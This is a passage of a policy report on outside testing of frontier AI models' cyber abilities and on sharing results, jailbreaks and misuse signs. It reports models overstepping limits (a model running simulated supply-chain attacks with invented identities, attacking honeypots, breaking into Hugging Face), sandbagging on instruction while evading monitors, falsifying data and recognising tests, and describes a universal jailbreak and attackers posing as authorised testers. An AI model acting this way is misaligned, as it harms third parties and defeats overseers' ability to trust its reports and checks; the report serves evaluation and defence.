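- OpenAI gave Astra a lot of time and computing, including up to 64 subagents, which are copies of a model that work on parts of a task. Irregular doesn't state how much time or how many tokens it allowed per challenge.
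- OpenAI supplied the targets' source code and let Astra use the web. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access.
- The two may not mean the same thing by "hardened". Irregular doesn't define a "fully hardened" target.

The browser results show how much the definition matters. In one FrontierCyber challenge, Astra exploited a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which an attacker would normally also have to escape. If OpenAI's experts had stopped after 29 hours, they would have reported a success against a hardened browser, even though the browser was missing some of its defences.

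When one tester succeeds and another fails, the success is better evidence of what a model can do, because the failure may only mean that the tester gave the model too little time or the wrong tools. However, outsiders cannot easily check OpenAI's success, because OpenAI withheld the product names, configurations and methods to protect people who had not yet installed a fix. The maintainers who received the vulnerability reports can confirm that the flaws exist, but only someone who has read the full records can confirm that Astra worked unaided.

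Some of OpenAI's benchmarks are better evidence than others. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then got in by recalling a different published flaw, which looks more like memory than discovery. Sandbox Bench is better evidence because all but one of its 22 targets contain zero-days, which Astra could not have memorised. The targets are the kinds of software OpenAI uses as a first layer of containment, such as file parsers and the proxies that filter outgoing traffic. Astra broke ten of the targets and Sol broke one.

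### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI announced the rating on 1 September with a summary of Astra's abilities that closely followed the first of the two conditions for Critical, which concerns zero-days in many hardened systems.

At the time, nobody had published evidence that fully met that condition. OpenAI had shown success against hardened targets but described only two. Irregular had succeeded against many kinds of real product, but it considered none of them fully hardened. OpenAI's browser attack also required a user to open a malicious file, and its operating-system attack required an account on the machine.

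Inferring "many" from two cases was still sensible, because finding new flaws in two very different hardened products suggests a general skill. Rating the model too low would also have been more dangerous than rating it too high. But the rating relied largely on OpenAI's own evidence, and the main outside test did not confirm it.

### UK AISI's simulated networks

UK AISI tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a network. Its cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step break-in to a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that preceded Mythos 5, became the first to complete it.

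OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the attack, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. At that point no model had completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. UK AISI also has a set of 95 narrower tasks. On the expert-level ones, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% on average, Mythos Preview 68.6%, and GPT-5.4 52.4%.

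In results from May, GPT-5.5 scored 3 out of 10 on The Last Ones. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Mythos improved from 3 out of 10 in April to 6 out of 10, and completed Cooling Tower in about 3 of 10 attempts. Tech Jack Solutions could not check the figures against UK AISI's own page.

Neither account explains why GPT-5.5 went from two successes to three. Most likely, the figures come from separate rounds of testing. UK AISI may have used a larger token budget, which can raise scores. The difference could also be luck, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time has a 28% chance of exactly two successes in ten attempts and a 25% chance of exactly three.

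Even the doubling of Mythos's score, from three to six out of ten, could be luck, because a model with a steady success rate of 45% would get either score about equally often. Its first successes on Cooling Tower are better evidence that the model or the test had changed. Ten attempts can show that a model is able to complete an attack, but are too few to rank models whose scores are this close.

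UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into a much harder range, a simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

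Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a test network that imitates a company doing sensitive research. It keeps the corporate, management and research systems in separate parts of the network, encrypts or signs internal traffic, and runs software that detects attacks on individual computers. The models started without login details. UK AISI gave them one goal, to obtain the scrambled password of the main administrator in the research part, and no advice on how to do it.

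| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. A model with a true success rate of 76% would succeed in all 11 runs only about one time in 20, so GPT-6 Astra's rate on this range is probably higher than that.

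But the range was easier than UK AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their traffic as internal, so they could reach protected systems without breaking in from outside. The institute had also switched off a group of Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. The group includes Credential Guard, which protects stored login secrets, and its absence may have mattered because the goal was to obtain such a secret. The systems also lacked patches released from September 2026 onwards.

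Zero Energy is still the best outside evidence for OpenAI's rating because it bears on the second condition for Critical, which is new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. Given only a high-level goal, the models formed and tested their own hypotheses, built tools and devised new techniques. The router fault means they didn't carry out a complete attack, and the target was a simulation. Even so, outsiders now have much better grounds for accepting the rating than they did in September, although the evidence arrived almost three months after OpenAI released the model.

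Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

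### Attacks on off-limits targets

During UK AISI's tests in July, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute also tested whether Astra would do the same, but in a fully simulated environment where other AI models generated the responses from the tools and the internet. Astra faced a difficult cyber challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident.

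Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes an attack in which Astra invented several people, sent harmless contributions to gain a simulated reviewer's trust, and used the other identities to post supportive comments. The reviewer then accepted the malicious code.

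OpenAI's system card gives lower figures for what appears to be the same evaluation. OpenAI also ran its own test for off-limits attacks and found none by Astra.

| Test | Off-limits target | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, published 28 September | Simulated open-source projects | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| UK AISI, in the system card, with no mention of the internet in the scope | Simulated open-source projects | 12% (60 of 499) | Not given |
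| UK AISI, in the system card, with the internet explicitly forbidden | Simulated open-source projects | 0.4% (2 of 500) | Not given |
| OpenAI's honeypot test | A service planted near the assigned target | 0% | 55.4% |

Neither OpenAI nor Help Net Security explains the gap between 12% and 29.2%. Chance is a poor explanation, because a model that attacks in 29.2% of runs should attack in about 146 of 499, not 60. A difference in counting probably doesn't explain it either, because the system card seems to count a range of malicious actions, which should give a higher figure than counting only completed attacks. The figures most likely come from different sets of runs. UK AISI was still doing follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, and it may have changed the scenarios, the prompts or the version of Astra. Until somebody publishes the reason, it is best to treat the figures as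 results of separate experiments and not average them.

The conflict with OpenAI's test is more important, because the two organisations ranked the models in opposite orders. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the benchmark that its models were attempting when they broke into Hugging Face. It then planted a honeypot, a tempting target that the model should leave alone, by putting a second copy of the hidden data in a nearby service. Stealing this copy was about as hard as solving one of the benchmark's easier problems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, seriously tried to steal the copy more than half the time. Astra never did, and solved 1.3% of the assigned problems legitimately.

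OpenAI tested whether a model would cheat by attacking the infrastructure around its task, while UK AISI tested whether a model would go onto what looked like the internet and deceive strangers. OpenAI had penalised Astra in training for cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks, though it didn't train the model on honeypots like these. Astra may have learned to leave test infrastructure alone but not other people's software. OpenAI acknowledges that its result, based on two planted services, is limited evidence about other situations.

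Skill may also explain part of the gap in UK AISI's results. A model has to write convincing malicious code and fool a reviewer to complete a supply-chain attack, so a less capable model would finish fewer attacks even if it were just as willing. Testers could separate willingness from skill by also counting attacks the model began but didn't finish.

Explicitly forbidding internet access reduced the rate in the system card from 12% to 0.4%, whereas telling Mythos 5 that its targets were real people had made no difference. Astra also tried to ask for permission in 81% of runs, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. But the simulation answered with an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 27% of runs Astra went ahead after receiving only this reply. In some of these runs, its chain of thought showed that it had recognised the message as automated. A test environment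 that can't pass such questions to a person should therefore answer "no" by default.

### Whether CAISI tested the models

It is unclear whether CAISI tested Astra or Mythos before release. A personal blog post, *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026), lists the US government among Astra's first testers, but this could refer to the small group that received the advanced cyber functions at launch. The system card's chapter on cyber capability names Irregular as the only outside tester.

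If CAISI did test either model, it doesn't seem to have published the results, as it has for other models. In late 2024 its predecessor and UK AISI released joint pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. UK AISI says that it and CAISI published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026. A confidential test of Astra would have informed American officials, but the public can't tell whether the US government agreed with the Critical rating, or even had enough evidence to form a view.

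### What the scores leave out

UK AISI tested Astra with its cyber safeguards off, so the scores don't measure how much an ordinary customer could do. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards separately. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting round the safeguards, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying the final version.

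The simulated networks also had no human defenders. In Zero Energy, automated software looked for attacks, but no security team investigated the alerts. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted almost two days, which would give a real team plenty of time to notice an intruder. That time is shrinking, since GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

Cheating, which UK AISI had found in all of its cyber capability evaluations, can also inflate a score. If a model takes the hidden data from the testing system, a simple grader may record a successful hack. ExploitGym guards against this by having a second AI system confirm that the model used the intended vulnerability. Graders can be wrong too. OpenAI found that the public grader for another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, could not reliably identify which flaw a model had triggered, so it built a replacement. Scores from the two graders aren't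 directly comparable, even though the benchmark has the same name.

Another problem with tests of behaviour is that models increasingly recognise them. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found that the model's reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence that the model was either well or badly aligned, because it had only three days for all its tests and the model so often expressed awareness of being evaluated.

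A model that recognises a test may behave better because it expects to be watched, or worse because it believes no real person can get hurt. Apollo's low rates could therefore understate the problem, and UK AISI's 29.2% could overstate it. Astra sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in UK AISI's simulation. But Mythos 5 had wrongly treated real targets as simulated, so an attack in a simulation is still cause for concern.

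A model that recognizes a test could also lower its capability score by choosing to hide its ability. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, it did, and even monitors designed to detect underperformance didn't catch it. Testers therefore have less reason to trust a surprisingly low score, though a verified success is still convincing. The result doesn't show that Astra would underperform without being told to.

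### What a usable test report contains

A lab reads an outside report to decide whether to change a model's rating, its safeguards or its release date. For that, it needs more than a score. The report should give:

- the exact version of the model, its reasoning setting and the safeguards that were on;
- the time, tokens, tools and internet access that the model had, and the number of attempts;
- the protections on each target, including any that the tester switched off or later found missing;
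- the model's starting position, the full instructions, and any fault that made the task easier or harder;
- the method for confirming each success and checking for cheating;
- the results as counts, alongside those of an earlier model under the same conditions;
- the reasons for failed runs, such as refusals, broken tools or an exhausted budget;
- any out-of-scope actions, and any signs that the model recognised the test.

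UK AISI's account of Zero Energy covers most of this, including the router fault, which weakened AISI's own headline result. Irregular's public account of Astra gives clear counts and a comparison with Sol, but leaves out the time limits and the definition of "fully hardened". Readers need both to reconcile Irregular's findings with OpenAI's. Irregular may have given them to OpenAI privately.

The report should then apply the results to each condition of the lab's threshold and conclude that the model met the condition, that it probably didn't, or that the test was inconclusive. For Astra in September, an outside tester might have written that the model could exploit zero-days in many real products, that it had failed against every fully hardened target within a stated number of hours, and that more time or access to source code might change the second result. OpenAI could have responded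 by paying for a longer test.

A government also needs to know what an attack would cost, how much skill the attacker would need and which defences slowed the model down. For example, a median cost of $429 per successful run would deter very few criminals who got hold of an unlocked Astra. After Zero Energy, Haigh advised organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, fix vulnerabilities within hours and disconnect old systems they can't patch or monitor.

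A tester can report before it has finished all its work. UK AISI's first results on supply-chain attacks appeared in the system card on the day OpenAI released Astra, with a note that the institute was still investigating how far the simulation had influenced the model. A short report before the release, with the unfinished work clearly marked, lets a lab act on the findings while it can still change its plans. The tester should date each version and explain any figure that later changes, such as the one that went from 12% to 29.2%.

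## Deciding which information goes to whom

A thorough test report on a model like Astra contains both harmless and dangerous information. If a lab shares the whole report with the same audience, it will either publish too much or tell too few people. A lab does better to split the contents by type and consider who could act on each part, what harm a leak would do and how soon the information will be out of date.

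### Six types of information

Capability results describe what a model managed to do in tests. Government institutes use them to plan their own tests, and cyber agencies use them to warn the organisations they protect. A score is of very little use to attackers, but a transcript of a successful attack may help them a lot. Results are most valuable before release, and a lab can share its expectations even earlier. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests that before a large training run starts, companies could disclose what capability level they expect and whether the model will approach a risk threshold. They could also name the outside testers and state how many weeks those testers will have. Testers could then have staff ready, and anyone could later compare the plan with what happened.

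A threat scenario describes how someone might use the model to cause severe harm. OpenAI considered three cyber scenarios for Astra: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. Banks and power companies can tell a lab whether its scenarios are realistic, and can prepare for them. Short outlines like these three are safe to publish, but a complete scenario that names the weak points of real payment systems would amount to an attack plan. It would stay dangerous for years because banks and power companies replace their equipment slowly.

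Details of safeguards help outside testers look for gaps, and customers need some of those details too. For example, OpenAI told customers that its monitoring for misaligned behaviour doesn't cover Astra in one of its programming interfaces and can't automatically pause certain requests in another. A company that uses those interfaces can add its own checks. Attackers would gain more from knowing the exact score at which a filter blocks a request, because they could reword the request until it passed. That knowledge becomes mostly useless when the lab retrains the filter.

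Jailbreaks, known ways of defeating a model's safeguards, are the most urgent to contain, because anyone who gets the prompts before the safeguards are repaired can start using them within minutes. Only the lab can make the repair, so it needs the exact prompts immediately. Other labs need them soon afterwards, because a jailbreak for one model may also work on another. Old jailbreaks are still useful for testing. OpenAI reran its collection against Astra to check that earlier repairs still held.

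Signs of real misuse include the internet addresses that attackers use, the accounts they open and the patterns in their requests. Targets and cyber agencies can act on these signs, as can other labs, whose models the attackers may try next. A leak could expose the victims or prompt the attackers to change their methods. An internet address may be useless to investigators within hours, but a group's habits can identify the group for months.

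Security lessons explain what went wrong and how to prevent it. They stay useful for years to everyone who runs similar tests, and leaking them does little harm once the fault is fixed. But publishing them may not be enough. UK AISI began its test with open internet access four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. A direct message telling all testing teams to close their networks that day might have worked better.

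### Information hazards

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has done some of the most detailed work on what to withhold from safety reports. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the contents of biological test reports into three tiers:

- public: the research question, general methods, models tested, example tasks, main findings and limitations;
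- trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers: complete threat scenarios, detailed methods and analysis, and the techniques testers used to get more out of the model;
- private: specific weaknesses of a model, its training data and private test datasets.

Information in the private tier can go to a wider group once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after a set time, such as 12 months. The Forum also warns of attention hazards, where even a report without instructions can point attackers towards something they hadn't considered.

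The test result can affect who gets which information. Some experts want more openness when a lab claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, because outsiders need the details to check the claim and those details are less likely to help an attacker. When a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. If OpenAI had published only that much about Astra, the public would have had little evidence for the most important finding. OpenAI published much more, including scores, time limits and the number of flaws Astra exploited in each group of targets.

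The scheme needs some changes for hacking. A dangerous biological method may work indefinitely, but a software update can make an exploit useless on every computer that installs it. Labs can therefore set earlier expiry dates for many cyber secrets than for biological ones, as long as they give people time to install the update.

The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients, about 40% with 50, and over 99% with 500. The benefit of sharing usually grows more slowly, because the first few recipients are often the only ones who can fix the problem. Some recipients are more careful than others, so a lab should worry more about one careless organisation than about several careful ones.

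### Tools for limiting spread

Security teams commonly mark sensitive messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell recipients how widely they may share the information. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the labels. Version 2.0, released in 2022, has four colours and a stricter form of amber.

| Label | Who may see the information | Example from a model test |
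|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual people who receive it | The exact prompts of a jailbreak that still works |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Signs that an attacker has targeted that organisation |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and those of the organisation's clients who need to know | Attack patterns that a security company can look for on its clients' computers |
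| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | A warning to all testing teams about a fault in a common tool |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A published test score |

The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share more widely has to ask the sender first. The difference between the two amber labels matters because a large security company may have thousands of clients. The protocol relies on trust and has no legal force of its own. It also doesn't specify how recipients should store or encrypt what they receive, so a lab has to add those instructions.

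A need-to-know list names the people who may see a document. If the document leaks, the lab has a short list of people to question, but somebody has to keep the list current as people change jobs.

Governments can also classify information, which makes unauthorised disclosure a crime and limits access to people with security clearances. Classification suits findings that draw on secret intelligence, but it works badly for jailbreak reports because many of the engineers who could repair the safeguards have no clearance. An agency that classifies a finding should try to tell the lab what to fix in an unclassified version.

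Redaction removes the dangerous details from a document so that more people can read the rest. It works best if the author writes the sensitive parts separately from the start, since surrounding sentences can give away the blacked-out text. With secure viewing, readers see the full document in a controlled room or on a computer that prevents copying. A determined reader can still memorise or photograph a page, so secure viewing works better for long records than for a jailbreak that fits in one sentence.

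### OpenAI's internal and public reports

OpenAI wrote two versions of its case for releasing Astra. The internal Safeguards Report, which informed the release decision, contains details that could help attackers. The public version is a summary in the system card.

The summary explains the general design of the safeguards. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns hacking, biological weapons or chemical weapons. If it does, a slower model reasons about the content and can block the answer. OpenAI also published unfavorable findings, including that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when instructed to. But readers of the summary cannot tell whether the omitted material would weaken OpenAI's argument.

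OpenAI published outlines of its three cyber threat scenarios. It withheld the details of three biological and chemical scenarios from the public because of the information hazard, but showed them to selected third parties for feedback. OpenAI doesn't mention any outside review of the full cyber scenarios. Such a review would be valuable because cyber agencies, banks and power companies know things about real attacks and networks that an AI lab is likely to miss.

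Private red teams, which are testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses, received more information than ordinary users. Four such organisations tried to jailbreak Astra through a special interface that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. In return, OpenAI asked for complete records of their attacks so that it could reproduce and fix any weakness. None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches could draw on Astra's chain of thought and the written safeguard policies, access that OpenAI acknowledges makes weaknesses easier to find. These searches did find new techniques that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

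### A common rating for jailbreaks

Labs that exchange jailbreaks need to agree on how serious each one is. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system, but it didn't name the partners or describe the system.

OpenAI's method for Astra gives some idea of what a scale might measure. OpenAI first checks how many more forbidden requests the model answers under the jailbreak. It then checks how much ability the model loses, since strange prompts can make a model perform worse. For hacking, OpenAI screens each jailbreak on part of the ExploitBench benchmark, then runs the full benchmark on those that pass.

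A jailbreak's danger depends on both the share of forbidden requests it gets answered and how much of the model's skill it preserves. Suppose one jailbreak gets answers to 90% of forbidden requests but leaves the model with only 10% of its usual success at writing exploits, while another gets answers to 30% but leaves the model with 80% of its usual success. Multiplying the figures gives 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second, so the second may be more dangerous even though it works on fewer requests. A full scale would also have to account for how much work the jailbreak takes and whether it works on other companies' models.

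A shared rating would let a lab tell governments and customers how serious a weakness is without revealing the prompts that exploit it. Software companies already do this with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws from 0 to 10. A lab might be tempted to underrate its own failures, so an outside tester should check a sample of the ratings.

### Signs of misuse in the GTG-1002 case

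Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, shows how a lab can share signs of misuse and what it may leave out. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

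The attackers told Claude they worked for a security company doing authorised tests, and split the work into steps that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made the main decisions. Claude also overstated its findings and invented some login details, so the attackers had to check its results.

During a ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The public learned of the campaign about two months after its detection. This order makes sense because victims can remove an intruder from their systems, while the public can do little in the first week.

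Security researchers criticised the public report because it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as internet addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, that defenders can search for on their own systems. An organisation that Anthropic hadn't contacted could learn how the group worked but couldn't easily check whether it was a victim. Anthropic had some excuse, because the group relied mostly on common, freely available tools, which leave fewer distinctive traces than custom-made ones. Still, a list of the addresses the group had used would have let more organisations search their old records.

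The report was more useful to other labs. Attackers could tell any company's model that they were authorised testers, and any lab can look for accounts that split an attack into many harmless-looking requests. A lab in Anthropic's position could write three versions of such a report: the full evidence for victims and cyber agencies, the account patterns for other labs, and a general description for everyone else.

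### The channels in late 2026

AI labs share information with each other mainly under a voluntary agreement that all the Frontier Model Forum's member firms signed in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in AI models, including jailbreaks; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate the models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures.

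Recipients may use the material only for safety and security, for instance to improve their tests or safeguards. This reduces the risk that sharing will give a competitor a commercial advantage. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reports that the exchange led to concrete improvements at member firms, but gives no examples that an outsider could check. As of May 2026, the Forum was still exploring how to share with governments and planned to include other AI companies. xAI and the Chinese labs are not members.

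The Forum also argues that voluntary sharing shouldn't trigger legal reporting duties, because companies would share less if it did. This argument serves the interests of the Forum's members, but it is probably true, especially for early warnings and near misses. A government can receive these voluntary reports and still learn about serious accidents by keeping a separate legal duty to report those accidents.

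Labs also talk to governments directly. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told a House subcommittee that many frontier developers have voluntary channels with the US government, including CAISI (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He urged Congress to strengthen existing channels before building new ones. He also argued that Mythos should not have surprised anyone, since AI agents had been finding zero-days for almost two years. In 2025, for example, researchers at Berkeley found 15 with the models of the time, and Google's Big Sleep agent found roughly 20. Much of this was public, which suggests that publishing a result doesn't ensure that officials notice it, and that someone has to tell them directly.

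The White House announced a new channel, the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, in July 2026. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that the clearinghouse is meant to stop AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure from working separately on the same flaw, and that the White House declined to name the companies involved. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* adds that developers of open-source AI models are taking part. Gold Eagle deals with software flaws, so a lab would need another channel to share a jailbreak or a capability result.

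The executive order behind Gold Eagle also called for a system through which companies would submit advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The system was due by early August, but the government had not publicly set it up when Gold wrote in mid-July. If it works as described, officials could get capability results earlier than they did through the public warning about Astra.

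In January 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which explains how companies can voluntarily report AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities to the agency, what to include and how to use the Traffic Light Protocol. Companies can still follow it, but a report to CISA may not reach the officials who are handling AI. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) found CISA "nowhere to be seen" in the government's latest AI security project.

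| Channel | What passes through it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Jailbreaks, threats to models and dangerous capabilities, among six companies | Active as of the Forum's May account |
| Direct links between labs and CAISI or UK AISI | Models, test results and details of safeguards | Active |
| Gold Eagle | Vulnerabilities in widely used software and infrastructure | Announced in July; the White House declined to name the companies |
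| CISA's playbook | Incidents and vulnerabilities that involve AI systems | Available, but CISA's role in AI work is uncertain |
| AI information-sharing centre | AI-related threats to critical infrastructure | Planned in 2025; apparently not operating |
| International network of AI institutes | Testing methods and joint exercises | No apparent route for urgent findings |

The Trump administration proposed the information-sharing centre in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It would resemble the centres that banks, hospitals and power companies already use to exchange warnings within their own industries. Meserole mentioned those older centres in his June testimony but did not mention one for AI.

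The international network began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. It works on testing methods, and since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Two institutes that trust each other, such as CAISI and UK AISI, are more likely to share urgent findings directly than through the network.

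Victims of AI-assisted attacks also have information to share. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) describes a 12 November meeting where a US task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report such attacks. A lab could compare these reports with its own records to find the accounts responsible, but only if someone passes the reports to the lab.

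### Who should receive what

The following division would suit a model suspected of having a Critical cyber capability. It draws on the Forum's three tiers but gives more information to those who can act quickly.

| Information | Government testers and cyber agencies | Outside testers | Other labs | Defenders and possible targets | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability results | Full results before release | Full results before they start | Summary | Summary, with the defences that slowed the model | Scores, methods and limitations at release |
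| Threat scenarios | Full version | Parts relevant to their tests | Outline | Parts about their own systems | Outline |
| Details of safeguards | Full version, if they test safeguards | Full version, if they test safeguards | General design and shared weaknesses | What protects them, and known gaps | General design |
| Jailbreaks | Rating at once; prompts if they test safeguards | Prompts, to check the repair | Prompts, if their models may be affected | Rating, if it affects them | Rating and general description after the repair |
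| Signs of misuse | All relevant evidence, the same day | Usually nothing | Account patterns and methods, the same day | Traces to search for, the same day | General account once the victims are safe |
| Security lessons | Short warning, the same day | Short warning, the same day | Short warning, the same day | Whatever affects their systems | Full account after the repair |

Suppose a private red team discovers that a model's cyber safeguards fail when someone spreads an attack over several accounts. The lab then finds in its records that an unknown group has already used this method to prepare break-ins at two water companies. The lab now has a jailbreak, signs of misuse, a detail of the safeguards and a security lesson, and it has to decide who gets each part.

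The red team sends the exact prompts to a few named engineers at the lab, marked TLP:RED. On the same day, the lab calls the two water companies and the national cyber agency. It gives them the group's internet addresses, the times of the activity and the systems the group was studying, marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT. It doesn't give the water companies the jailbreak, because they couldn't do anything with it. The lab would normally block the accounts at once, but it might ask the agency first, since a sudden block would alert the group. If a break-in looks imminent, the lab shouldn't wait for an answer.

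On Tuesday, the lab sends other labs the prompts and account patterns through the Frontier Model Forum's channel, so they can test their own safeguards and look for the same group. The cyber agency sends other water companies the addresses to search for, marked TLP:GREEN, without naming the two targets. If one of the targets is abroad, the agency also has to call its foreign counterpart, because neither the Forum nor Gold Eagle is set up to reach a water company in another country.

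The lab repairs the safeguards over the next week, and the red team checks the repair. A month later, the lab publishes the jailbreak's rating, how long the weakness existed, how many organisations the group targeted and the general lesson that monitors must connect related accounts. It leaves out the prompts, because minor changes might make them work again. If the group had also found a new flaw in the water companies' software, the lab would have reported it separately to the maintainer.

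### The dispute over publication

Those who favour wider publication argue that outsiders can correct only the mistakes they can see. OpenAI and UK AISI reported different rates of off-limits attacks by Astra, and because both figures are public, any reader can ask why they differ. If the figures had gone only to a trusted group, nobody outside it could have asked. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) makes a similar case for biological tests. Labs sometimes test under severe time pressure, and the science of testing is young, so a wider group of experts could find improvements that a lab's own staff missed. McCaslin and colleagues developed a reporting checklist, STREAM, for this purpose.

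Smaller defenders also have a claim to the information. Meserole warned that automated hacking may make it worthwhile to attack poorly protected water companies, hospitals and local governments that skilled attackers previously wouldn't have bothered with. Few of these organisations belong to a trusted network, so when labs restrict information, those that already have the best security teams tend to get the most. Restricting information also lets a lab hide an embarrassing failure by calling it sensitive.

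The case for restricting information starts with the fact that nobody can withdraw it once it is published. Attackers read the same reports as defenders, and a capable model can help them turn a general description into a working method. Attackers also have the easier task, because they need only one useful idea while a defender has to protect every system. A small hospital may have one technician, who has no time to study a long technical report and needs an update to install or an address to block. Publishing more could even hurt that technician by burying urgent warnings among the rest.

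The two sides disagree much less when they consider one type of information at a time. Jailbreaks should clearly be restricted until they are fixed, because only the lab can fix its safeguards and earlier publication helps almost nobody but attackers. Scores, test conditions, limitations and security lessons give attackers little and let outsiders check the lab, so they should normally be public. It is harder to decide who should get signs of misuse, since thousands of organisations could use them but a public list would show attackers what investigators know. Sharing these signs widely but privately seems best, which requires channels that small organisations can join.

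Labs' secrecy is most troubling when they withhold the evidence for their own claims that a model is safe to release. A partial solution is to adapt Belfield's proposal for the security of training runs, in which a company would state publicly whether it considers its security sufficient and give its home government the details behind that judgement. OpenAI could similarly let a government institute read the Safeguards Report in full. The institute could then state publicly whether the summary omits anything that would change a reader's view of the release.

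## Reporting newly found vulnerabilities to those who can fix them

When a model breaks into a current version of real software during a test, it has often found a flaw that also exists on other people's computers. Somebody then has to tell the software's maintainer, however the result affects the model's rating. OpenAI and Irregular both found zero-days when testing Astra. OpenAI is reporting the two it found to the maintainers, and Irregular says disclosure of all the flaws from its tests is under way.

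American and British law generally doesn't require people who find a flaw to report it, so any duty to do so comes from professional custom and the labs' own policies. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws it finds in other people's software through research, code review or its own use of a product. The policy gives nobody else any legal rights, and OpenAI reserves the right to depart from it.

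A tester also has a reason to delay a report. Once a fix is public, later models may learn about the flaw in training, which makes the flaw less useful for testing them. A testing contract should therefore state who reports each flaw and how soon, so that nobody keeps a flaw secret to preserve a benchmark.

### The steps of coordinated disclosure

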